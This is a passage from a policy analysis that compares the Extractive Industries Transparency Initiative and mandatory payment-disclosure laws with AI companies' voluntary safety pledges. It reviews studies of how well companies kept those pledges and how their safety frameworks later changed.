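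Moberg and Rich admitted that even simple decisions could be "debilitatingly slow", but said that a decision lasts once everyone has agreed to it. They also wanted to keep difficult countries in the forum, both to preserve it and because membership had given activists some protection.

Azerbaijan offers some support for this. Campaigners got concessions while the country was a member, and some pleaded with the Board not to suspend it. But a forum protects campaigners only while they can use it to disagree with the government, and the Board's patience also gave the government time. The coalition became less independent in the nearly two and a half years between the Board's first finding that the situation was unacceptable and the suspension.

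Moberg and Rich thought that governing by consensus among such different parties was worth the effort in only a few areas of development, including natural resources. They also acknowledged that the EITI can't create political will where a government has none.

### Beyond these two cases

Azerbaijan is an extreme case, but weak participation by civil society is common. Rustad and colleagues collected assessments of its role in the committees, and only 29% were favourable. One reason may be that even committees in freer countries depend on the government for money and staff.

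MSI Integrity, an organisation that studies multi-stakeholder schemes, reviewed how the EITI's national committees govern themselves. The Board received its recommendations at the 2015 meeting where it downgraded Azerbaijan. They included reviewing the policy on per diems (daily allowances for members who attend) and making national secretariats more accountable to their committees. An allowance can help a poor community group take part, but it can also make the group's representative reluctant to annoy whoever pays it. One Board member objected that per diems were a matter for sovereign states. O'Donnell and Ibadoglu wanted the Board to deal with MSI Integrity's recommendations as a whole, but the Board agreed to act only on those about allowances.

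If seats on a committee achieve little, pressure from outside might do better. Publish What You Pay, a campaign coalition, applied such pressure and wanted mandatory disclosure from the start. *Extractive Industries and Corruption* (Kasekende, Abuka and Sarr, 2016), a study for the African Economic Research Consortium, tested both approaches on 63 resource-rich countries, using the change in each country's corruption score between 2002 and 2010. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more corruption.

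| Estimated effect on the change in corruption | Ordinary regression | Correcting for self-selection |
|---|---|---|
| EITI membership | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.060 to 0.070 |
| Publish What You Pay presence | 0.018 (not significant) | 0.070 to 0.077 |

Neither approach was associated with less corruption. After the correction, both were associated with significantly more.

The second column probably isn't evidence of harm. Before any adjustment, corruption scores rose by about 0.02 on average among both EITI members and non-members. The correction estimates two equations together, one for which countries join and one for how their corruption scores change. By its estimates, members would have done better than other countries even without the EITI, so merely matching them showed up as a negative effect of joining. That result depends on quite a strong assumption, that a country's investment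 level in 2002 affected whether it joined but had no other influence on later changes in its corruption score. Many members had also barely started. Iraq, Afghanistan and Indonesia became candidates only in 2010, the last year of the data.

The study also doesn't show which approach works better. Kasekende and colleagues modelled EITI membership and Publish What You Pay separately, and the two sets of countries looked very similar on average, so they probably overlapped a good deal. The estimates are also too close to rank.

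Kasekende and colleagues suspect that disclosure fails to reduce corruption where civil society is too weak to use it. They can't test this with their data, which show only whether organisations in a country had joined the Publish What You Pay campaign, not whether those organisations could open a bank account or criticise the government safely. A better test would compare countries where campaigners have those freedoms with countries where they are formally represented but lack them.

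## Oil and mining companies: from voluntary to mandatory reporting

Publish What You Pay wanted binding laws from the start, and it eventually got several. The United States passed one in 2010, the European Union in 2013 and Canada in 2014, each requiring oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they pay to governments. The EITI was seven years old when the first of these laws passed. One recent study credits companies that had endorsed the EITI with helping to get the laws passed, while some critics think the voluntary scheme delayed them.

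### What the laws require

The EITI works through the country that owns the oil, while the newer laws work through the country where a company has its headquarters or sells its shares. A London oil company must therefore report what it pays even in a country that has never joined the EITI. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter, 2020) describes the European and Canadian rules. The American rule appears in *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

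| | Law passed | First financial years covered | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | June 2013 | 2015 to 2017, depending on the country | Listed companies and large unlisted ones |
| Canada | December 2014 | Those starting from June 2015 | Listed companies and large unlisted ones |
| United States | July 2010 | 2023, for most companies | Companies that file annual reports with the SEC |

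Norway adopted its own rules in 2013, similar to the European Union's, and it applied them a year before anyone else. Companies in Europe and Canada break their payments down by type, by the government body that received them and by project, such as a single oil field. Rauter notes that EITI reports at the time seldom broke payments down by project, which made suspiciously low payments harder to spot.

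In *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments*, Healy and Serafeim found that companies very rarely disclosed their payments voluntarily. They took this as a sign that companies and their investors expected to lose something from disclosure.

The laws don't make the EITI redundant. In an interview the EITI published while she was its chair, Clare Short argued that state-owned and unlisted companies hold a large majority of the world's oil. Foreign stock exchange rules can't cover most of these companies, but the EITI can in any country that joins.

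### Fourteen years to the first American reports

The American law is section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a package of financial reforms. It required the SEC to write the detailed rule, which took the SEC three attempts.

The SEC adopted its first rule in August 2012. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's lobby group, sued, and a federal court threw the rule out in July 2013. The court held that the SEC had wrongly read the law as requiring each company's report to be public, and had not properly explained why it refused an exemption for countries that prohibit disclosure.

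The second rule, of June 2016, was similar to the European and Canadian ones. Companies could file their European or Canadian reports with the SEC instead of writing new ones, according to Torys' *New "Publish What You Pay" Rules Adopted by SEC* (2016). Congress cancelled this rule on 14 February 2017. Representative Jeb Hensarling said that it could cost companies $591 million a year and would give valuable information to state-owned rivals in China and Russia. Six senators who voted to cancel it shared the concern about American companies' competitiveness, but they also wrote that they strongly supported anti-corruption policies and wanted transparency consistent with European standards, which is hard to reconcile with their vote.

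Congress had cancelled the rule but left section 1504 in place, so the SEC had to write another rule that was not "substantially the same". It adopted this third rule in December 2020. Commissioner Lee (2020) objected that companies could now combine payments so much that the reports would "obscure information crucial to anti-corruption efforts".

Companies with a December year-end had to file their first reports by 26 September 2024, according to Covington's *First resource extraction payment disclosures due by September 26 2024* (2024). Chevron's report showed that it paid $6.25 billion to Nigeria, Angola and Equatorial Guinea in 2023, about three times the $1.99 billion it paid in the United States, where it produced the most oil and gas. Bloomberg's *Chevron Paid More to African Petrostates Than the US in 2023* (2024) points out that Americans can own the minerals under their land, so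 their government tends to collect less in royalties. The gap is therefore not evidence that Chevron underpaid anyone, but Americans could not have discussed it before the filing. *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (Tucker and Holmes, 2025) told companies that the reports were still compulsory the following year.

### The United States joins the EITI and leaves

During this dispute, the American government also tried voluntary reporting at home. It announced in autumn 2011 that it would implement the EITI, set up a national committee in December 2012 and became a candidate in March 2014 (Gould, 2017, *US Department of the Interior statement*). The government's part went fairly well. The Interior Department built a public website with revenue figures for each company, and its Office of Inspector General found significant progress towards compliance.

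Few of the 44 companies that the EITI required to report the taxes they had paid did so in the first American report, published in 2015. Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Statement on U.S. Government Withdrawal from EITI* notes that American oil companies had said they would report their taxes only when section 1504 legally required it. Meanwhile, the API, which had a representative on the national committee, was lobbying to get rid of the rule that would have put section 1504 into effect.

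On 2 November 2017, nine months after Congress cancelled that rule, the United States stopped implementing the EITI. In its letter, the government said that the EITI "does not fully account for the U.S. legal framework", and officials had earlier cited the Trade Secrets Act and tax reporting laws as obstacles, according to WGBH's *US withdraws anti corruption groups oil and petroleum rules* (2017). The Natural Resource Governance Institute replied that no legal obstacle existed, since companies such as Kosmos Energy had published their taxes voluntarily. But voluntary publication by companies doesn't show that the government could publish their taxes without their consent.

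The Center for Global Development suggested that the government may also have wanted to avoid an embarrassing result in a Validation due in April 2018, or given in to companies worried about privacy and costs. An industry representative told the Oil & Gas Journal, in *Watching government*, that American audits already ensured that payments matched receipts. This is a reasonable defence of the country's bookkeeping, but the audits don't give the public tax figures.

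Fredrik Reinfeldt, then chair of the EITI, said the cancellation of the SEC rule was a setback that undermined the initiative's work. The EITI had asked companies to volunteer information that a law was about to make them publish. Once the law looked unlikely to take effect, companies had little reason to agree.

### Chevron's letter

Companies can also endorse the EITI internationally as "supporting companies", and some of these sit on its Board. Chevron had a seat from the Board's beginning until June 2022. In February 2018, campaign groups including Oxfam and Global Witness asked the EITI to remove Chevron and ExxonMobil from the Board, saying the companies had undermined the EITI's work, according to BusinessLive's *NGOs want Exxon and Chevron kicked off anti-corruption extractive industries body* (2018).

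On 28 September 2023, Chevron wrote to Helen Clark, the EITI's chair, that it was ending its support for the organisation. According to the EITI, Chevron wanted to focus on environmental and social reporting and on the financial disclosures required by the countries where it operates. The company promised to stay on national committees and to keep disclosing its payments in EITI countries. ConocoPhillips had already left, telling the EITI that it now had few operations in member countries.

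Two civil society members of the Board did not accept Chevron's explanation. In an article for Publish What You Pay, they accused the company of spending years undermining disclosure laws, and asked whether it had used the EITI as a "fig leaf" for its reputation. Chevron's spokesman told Bloomberg in 2024 that the company "supports well-designed financial disclosure requirements".

The EITI's rules allowed this dispute to arise. Its expectations require supporting companies to declare their support publicly, but Oxfam America complained of a "lobbying loophole", because nothing stopped a company from making that declaration and then lobbying against the Standard. Many companies also fail to meet the existing expectations. The same two Board members cited an EITI assessment in which 73% of supporting companies fell short on revealing who owns them, and 27% on publishing contracts.

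Short had predicted that mandatory rules would strengthen the EITI, because companies that must report at home would want more countries to join so that their competitors had to report too. Chevron instead gave its legal reporting duties as a reason to leave. But it had never been keen on mandatory disclosure, so its exit is weak evidence of how a company that wanted the laws would behave.

### Companies that wanted a law

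Some companies wanted reporting to be mandatory. Tang, Elfenbein and Pasipanodya (2025), in *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries*, studied oil and mining companies around the world that had endorsed the EITI. At first, their endorsement made it harder for them to win licences in highly corrupt countries. They then campaigned hard for laws that would make their competitors report payments too. Once those laws took effect, the early endorsers gained "significant, sustained advantages".

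The early losses resemble the threat to BP's concessions in Angola after it promised to disclose on its own. Once every bidder has to publish, secretive companies lose an advantage that open companies have already learned to compete without. An AI developer that discloses more than its rivals might want a law requiring disclosure for the same reason, though this is only an inference.

This is the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can lead to a binding one. However, Tang and colleagues call the later gains "substantial" in their abstract without giving a figure there, so the gains are hard to compare with the earlier losses. Self-selection is a problem here too. Companies that expected regulation at home may have both endorsed the EITI and lobbied for a law, in which case the EITI needn't have caused the lobbying. The study also measures commercial success rather than corruption, and a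 company can win more licences without the host country losing any less money to corruption.

The French oil company Total illustrates the second problem. In February 2020 it told the SEC that an American rule should "restore a level playing field", Rauter reports. Total had by then been subject to a French reporting law for five years, so it had a good reason to want the same for its American competitors, whether or not it cared about the EITI.

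### What mandatory reporting did to payments and investment

Rauter tested whether the European and Canadian laws changed companies' conduct abroad. The study uses difference-in-differences, this time comparing companies instead of countries. The laws took effect in different years in different places, and companies from the United States, China, Australia and elsewhere remained uncovered. Rauter could therefore compare covered and uncovered companies extracting the same type of resource in the same country and year.

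| Outcome | Covered companies relative to uncovered ones | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to host governments | +12% | EITI reports from 13 countries, 2010–2016 |
| New investment in a host country | −28% | Company accounts, 2010–2017 |
| Chance of bidding in an African oil or gas auction | −10 percentage points | 36 auctions in 8 countries |
| Chance of winning a licence in an African country in a given year | −0.8 percentage points | 1,250 licences in 28 countries, 2000–2018 |

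The payment figures used to test the mandatory reporting laws came from the EITI, a voluntary scheme. Its country reports list both companies that the laws covered and companies that they did not, for years before and after the laws.

The 12% is probably an underestimate. Rauter measures payments as a percentage of the company's total assets, adds one and takes the logarithm. A 12% rise in "one plus the percentage" means a larger rise in the percentage itself, about 24% for a company that had paid 1% of its assets.

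Companies seem to have paid more because they feared for their reputations. The increase was larger among companies that appeared often in the business press and among those that campaign groups had targeted before, although the latter difference is significant only at the 10% level. It was also larger in the most corrupt host countries, at about 32% against 9% in the others. These results fit U4's "name-and-shame" model better than most of the evidence about the EITI does. They also suggest that campaigners matter even if they never read a particular report, as long as companies think they might.

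The fall in investment is less welcome. Covered companies cut new investment by 0.78% of their total assets per host country, relative to uncovered ones. To check whether other changes in the countries that passed the laws had caused this, Rauter also compared companies within the same home country, which had to start reporting at different times depending on their financial year-ends. This comparison also showed a fall in investment.

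Much of the business apparently went to competitors that the laws didn't cover. These companies invested more after the laws took effect, and the total number of bids in African auctions stayed about the same even though covered companies bid less. The result for licences won is weaker and is significant only at the 10% level.

This shift makes the 28% harder to interpret. If the laws make covered companies invest $14 less, and their competitors take up the same projects and invest $14 more, the gap between them is $28, but the host country has lost no investment. The comparison works best when the laws don't affect uncovered companies, and Rauter's own evidence suggests that they did.

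A host country can still lose if the company that takes over a licence is worse at drilling. Rauter found, using data on 119 oil and gas blocks in four countries, that output per well fell after a licence passed to a company not covered by the reporting rules. Rauter estimated the average fall at about 3.5%, but did so by treating the purchase of a 36% stake as if it were a 36% increase in a stake, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

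Investors expected the laws to be expensive. Around the events that made the laws more likely to pass, covered companies lost 2.8% of their market value, or roughly $1.6 billion for the average company in the sample. This helps explain why the API opposed section 1504 so strongly.

Rauter acknowledges that the study does not measure bribes, so companies may have paid governments more because they bribed officials less or only because low payments looked bad. The study covers at most five years after the laws began and doesn't show whether host countries ended up better off overall. Rauter blames the distortions on the laws' uneven coverage, not on disclosure itself, and expects them to shrink if more countries adopt similar laws. Researchers should be able to test that prediction with the American reports that began in 2024.

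The companies in Rauter's study did worse under mandatory reporting, while those in Tang and colleagues' study did better. Both results could be right, because early endorsers may have outperformed other newly covered companies while covered companies as a group lost business to companies the laws didn't cover.

### Did the EITI delay the laws?

Rustad and colleagues report the opposite view of the EITI's influence. Some critics think it drew policymakers' attention away from binding rules and softened campaigners' demands. It also let opponents of such rules say that a constructive, voluntary scheme was already dealing with the problem. The evidence for this last point comes from interviews one of the researchers held with oil executives at a 2011 EITI conference in Paris. The interviews show that opponents made the argument, but not that it persuaded any legislator.

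The claim about campaigners looks weak. In *Oil, mining industry anti-corruption efforts moving too slowly; mandatory regulations needed*, published before the EITI's 2009 conference in Doha, Oxfam praised the scheme's governance but also called for mandatory rules. Publish What You Pay never dropped its demand for such rules. In a letter headed *Dodd-Frank Act, Cardin-Lugar anti-corruption provision (Section 1504), SEC rule*, European campaigners were still pressing the SEC to match Europe's rules.

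The EITI also does not explain the fourteen-year delay after Dodd-Frank. A lawsuit and a vote in Congress caused much of it, and the main objections the SEC recorded from Congress were about costs, jobs and competition. If the EITI delayed mandatory reporting, it probably did so between 2003 and 2010. But governments and stock exchange regulators were already resisting mandatory rules before the EITI existed, so they might have done nothing without it.

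The EITI influenced the American law. Section 1504 requires the SEC to follow the EITI's guidelines, where practicable, in deciding which payments count. On the eve of the first SEC rule in 2012, Short also insisted that the American and European requirements were "complementary to, and not in conflict with" the EITI's own. This suggests that the EITI was not designed to block legislation, though the American law had already passed by then.

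Lobbying records would provide better evidence. Researchers could collect companies' letters to legislators and regulators from 2003 onwards and note when each company first supported or opposed a binding rule and whether it cited the EITI as a reason. Tang and colleagues' view would gain support if endorsers began to back a law before any law covered them, and did so more often than similar companies that had not endorsed the scheme. If proposals failed between 2003 and 2010 after legislators accepted that the EITI was enough, that would favour the critics. Both views could be true of different companies, since Chevron and ExxonMobil sat on the EITI's Board while campaigners accused them of working against the scheme.

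Logging would also be a useful comparison, because the EITI was not set up to cover it. The European directives require logging companies, like oil, gas and mining companies, to report payments. Legislators may simply have copied the mining rules, but if the records show a separate campaign for the logging rules, the voluntary scheme was less necessary to the laws than its supporters think.

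## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges by AI companies

The AI industry's first major promises to governments were also voluntary. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

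*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the White House pledges, calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### What the companies promised the White House

Some of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check, at least in part, but others are so broad that almost any large technology company could claim to meet them. In the table, "red-teaming" means attacking a model to find its flaws, and "weights" are the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could copy.

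| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | Whether the tests covered the listed risks, such as biological weapons and self-replication | How much testing is enough |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | Whether the company joined a forum | What it must share, since it only has to "work toward" sharing |
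| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Whether it has a programme to detect insider threats | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a bounty or prize exists | Which flaws qualify |
| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | Whether a watermark and a detection tool exist | How robust the mark must be |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | Whether each report covers the listed topics | When the report is due |
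| 7. Research risks to society | Very little | What "protecting children" requires |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Very little | How much effort is enough |

The scope was also narrow. In July 2023, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then released. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have argued that it did not have to issue a report. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own current best model.

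### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledges, and gives every company one point or none on each. It uses only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and excludes press reports and leaks.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

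Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, averaging 92%. However, half of them got full marks because their models don't produce sound or images. The eight whose models do averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the difference seems to come from Palantir. In the detailed results, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as zero and about 18% if it is left out.

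These default points also raise the overall average. Eight companies received four points each for content they don't generate, and Palantir received three for weights. Removing those 35 points from both the total awarded and the maximum possible lowers the average from 53% to about 50%.

OpenAI's score for public reporting shows how the method works. This commitment has seven indicators.

| What the company should report | Points | Reason |
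|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1 | OpenAI described them when it released its o1 model |
| Limitations | 0 | The o1 system card covered safety problems but not the model's limitations as a whole |
| Appropriate uses | 0 | The usage policies listed only prohibited uses |
| Inappropriate uses | 1 | The usage policies covered these |
| Safety evaluations | 1 | The system card included them |
| Risks to society | 1 | The card assessed weapons risks and effects on occupations |
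| Adversarial testing | 1 | The card gave results from outside red-teaming |

OpenAI scored five points out of seven (71%) on the reporting commitment. Nvidia scored six (86%), losing only the point for safety evaluations, because it had published none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every indicator counts equally, so Nvidia scored higher than OpenAI despite omitting what is arguably the most important item.

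The pledge asked companies to report both their models' capabilities and their safety evaluations. All 16 companies reported capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a product. Only five reported safety evaluations that met the standard.

Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random, each at the final rate of 53%, would agree about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the pledges, and the whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

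### What a zero means

A company gets a zero if it did not do what it promised, or if it did but published too little to show it, so a zero does not by itself show that a company was careless. Adobe got no point for internal red-teaming because it says it red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but did not make clear which risks the tests covered. Anthropic also missed a point because its policy described tools for controlling access but did not specifically mention restricting access to model weights.

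Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything. Amazon said it used several kinds of red-teaming but did not give the results it had promised to report. A zero on public reporting is much better evidence of a broken promise than a zero on the other commitments, provided the pledge covered the model.

A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own statements and gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies received the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government.

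The lenient marking may explain why the vaguest commitments did not score worst. The commitment to research societal risks averaged 55%, while the much more concrete commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Companies have every reason to publicise such rewards if they want people to claim them, so those that disclosed nothing probably had no suitable programme.

### Practices older than the pledge

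Even a point that a company deserved doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which includes the six months before anyone signed. Their references also include company documents from 2022, such as Scale AI's acceptable use policy.

The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, and the September signatories about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the same self-selection that makes EITI members hard to compare with other countries.

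Government access to models is the clearest candidate for a real change. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their new models before and after release. The institute did not exist when they made the pledge, so they can't have been doing this already. But none of the other 14 companies got the point for sharing information with government.

Four developers made a similar promise at Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023, agreeing to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

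### Seoul: a document and a deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories had already made the White House pledge: the seven companies from July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the companies' frameworks were due.

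Each company had to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says that companies will set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how they will keep risks below them. If they can't keep risks below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They may change their approach, but must publicly explain why.

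The Seoul pledge was much easier to check than most of the White House list, because it called for a specific document by a specific date. Civil society's role was still weak. Companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as campaigners and academics were involved in assessing risks, so a company could apparently comply by saying they were not.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, so it is well informed but not disinterested. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the other companies did.

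| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safety framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something else published | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies in the last two rows as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

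The deadline seems to have worked on the companies that were willing to publish. Anthropic had released its framework in September 2023, well before Seoul. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, and its March 2025 edition counted 12. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies announced more than half of the 12 in 2025, so most of the later ones came within a few weeks of the summit. Companies may also have been preparing for legislation, but this clustering is the best evidence from either set of pledges that a voluntary promise changed what companies published.

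xAI only half met the deadline, publishing a draft in February 2025 and a finished version in August. After March the count stayed at 12 for the rest of the year, although campaigners had publicly criticised the companies that fell short. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Mistral, Meta and xAI. One of its spokespeople warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them, which is much the same worry as Öge had about governments that joined the EITI.

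### What the frameworks contained

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Provisions that could stop a company from launching a product are less common. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

Only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks containing all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count may slightly understate compliance, because the Seoul text also allowed companies to define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. Cohere's framework is a weaker case because it concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. These are serious, but the promise was mainly about risks on the scale of a biological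 weapon.

A framework can include every element and still commit the company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they borrowed standards from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

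### Late and missing system cards

The White House pledge asked for a report on every significant new model within its scope but set no deadline, and several reports came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, calling the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, after journalists and researchers had complained. xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and published one in August, after public criticism from safety researchers at rival companies.

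Criticism probably led Google to publish its model card sooner. The company had said it would publish one when the model became generally available, but it did so about two months before then. xAI may have been working on its card anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and did not publish one despite criticism. It said that the model was not at the frontier and so didn't need one. This was consistent with the narrow scope of the White House pledge, but it shows how much depends on the company's own judgement of which models count. Even a card published a few weeks late is much less useful, because outsiders can no longer raise an objection before the release.

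### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

The main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google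 DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

In exchange, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, outside review and a public roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method that found at least as many ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met it in October 2026, nearly three months early. Unlike most of the White House commitments, this goal had a date and a stated test, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

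The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, argued that the old policy read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have said so from the start.

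The same post on the Effective Altruism Forum includes a defence of revising such policies, which holds that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but easy to fix what isn't working, and that people should judge each change on its merits. That is sensible up to a point, since nobody in 2023 knew how to write these policies well. But Anthropic's stated reason for its revision was that rivals had not followed, and a promise to pause was supposed to hold even if rivals kept racing.

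It is unclear whether the change also broke the Seoul pledge. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the pledge requires, and the pledge allows a company's approach to evolve. But it doesn't specify whether this includes abandoning the commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't control.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applies to releases, whereas the old promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes. Still, it is a costly step by a company that had given up its formal promise to pause, so the text of a framework may be a poor guide to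 what a company will do.

### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. In April 2025, about ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI revised the framework and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

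In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level, and said that the rating required stronger safeguards. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

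OpenAI adopted an expensive safeguard after Astra crossed a threshold the company had written in advance, which is how a framework is meant to work. But the incident alone might have led OpenAI to adopt the safeguard, and OpenAI both set the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that August. New evidence is a good reason to revise a policy, but a company has the most to gain from looser rules just as its first model becomes subject to the strictest ones. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

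### Why companies withhold detail

Companies have a good argument for saying little about the security of their model weights, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security, so other companies could probably say more without much risk. A company may also lack the right to publish information it has shared with a government or another company.

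The Seoul text lets companies withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. This compromise is reasonable in principle, but each company decides what is disproportionate, and the public can't tell whether an omission is justified.

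Security concerns can't explain all of the gaps. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether it covered AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. The researchers suggest that all signatories publish something similar six months after making a pledge, showing what they changed as a result.

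The argument from competition supports legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI laws and lists what Anthropic has already done voluntarily towards them. This approach resembles that of the early EITI supporters who campaigned for laws to bind their competitors, although the comparison is an inference and Amodei may simply think the laws are needed.

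Governments would also need the means to check what companies tell them, and many seem poorly prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker on verification than on setting up institutions. It calls for a way to check safety commitments and track them over time. Its contributors include staff of MiniMax, which had still not published its promised framework at the end of 2025.

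## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Hiroshima reports

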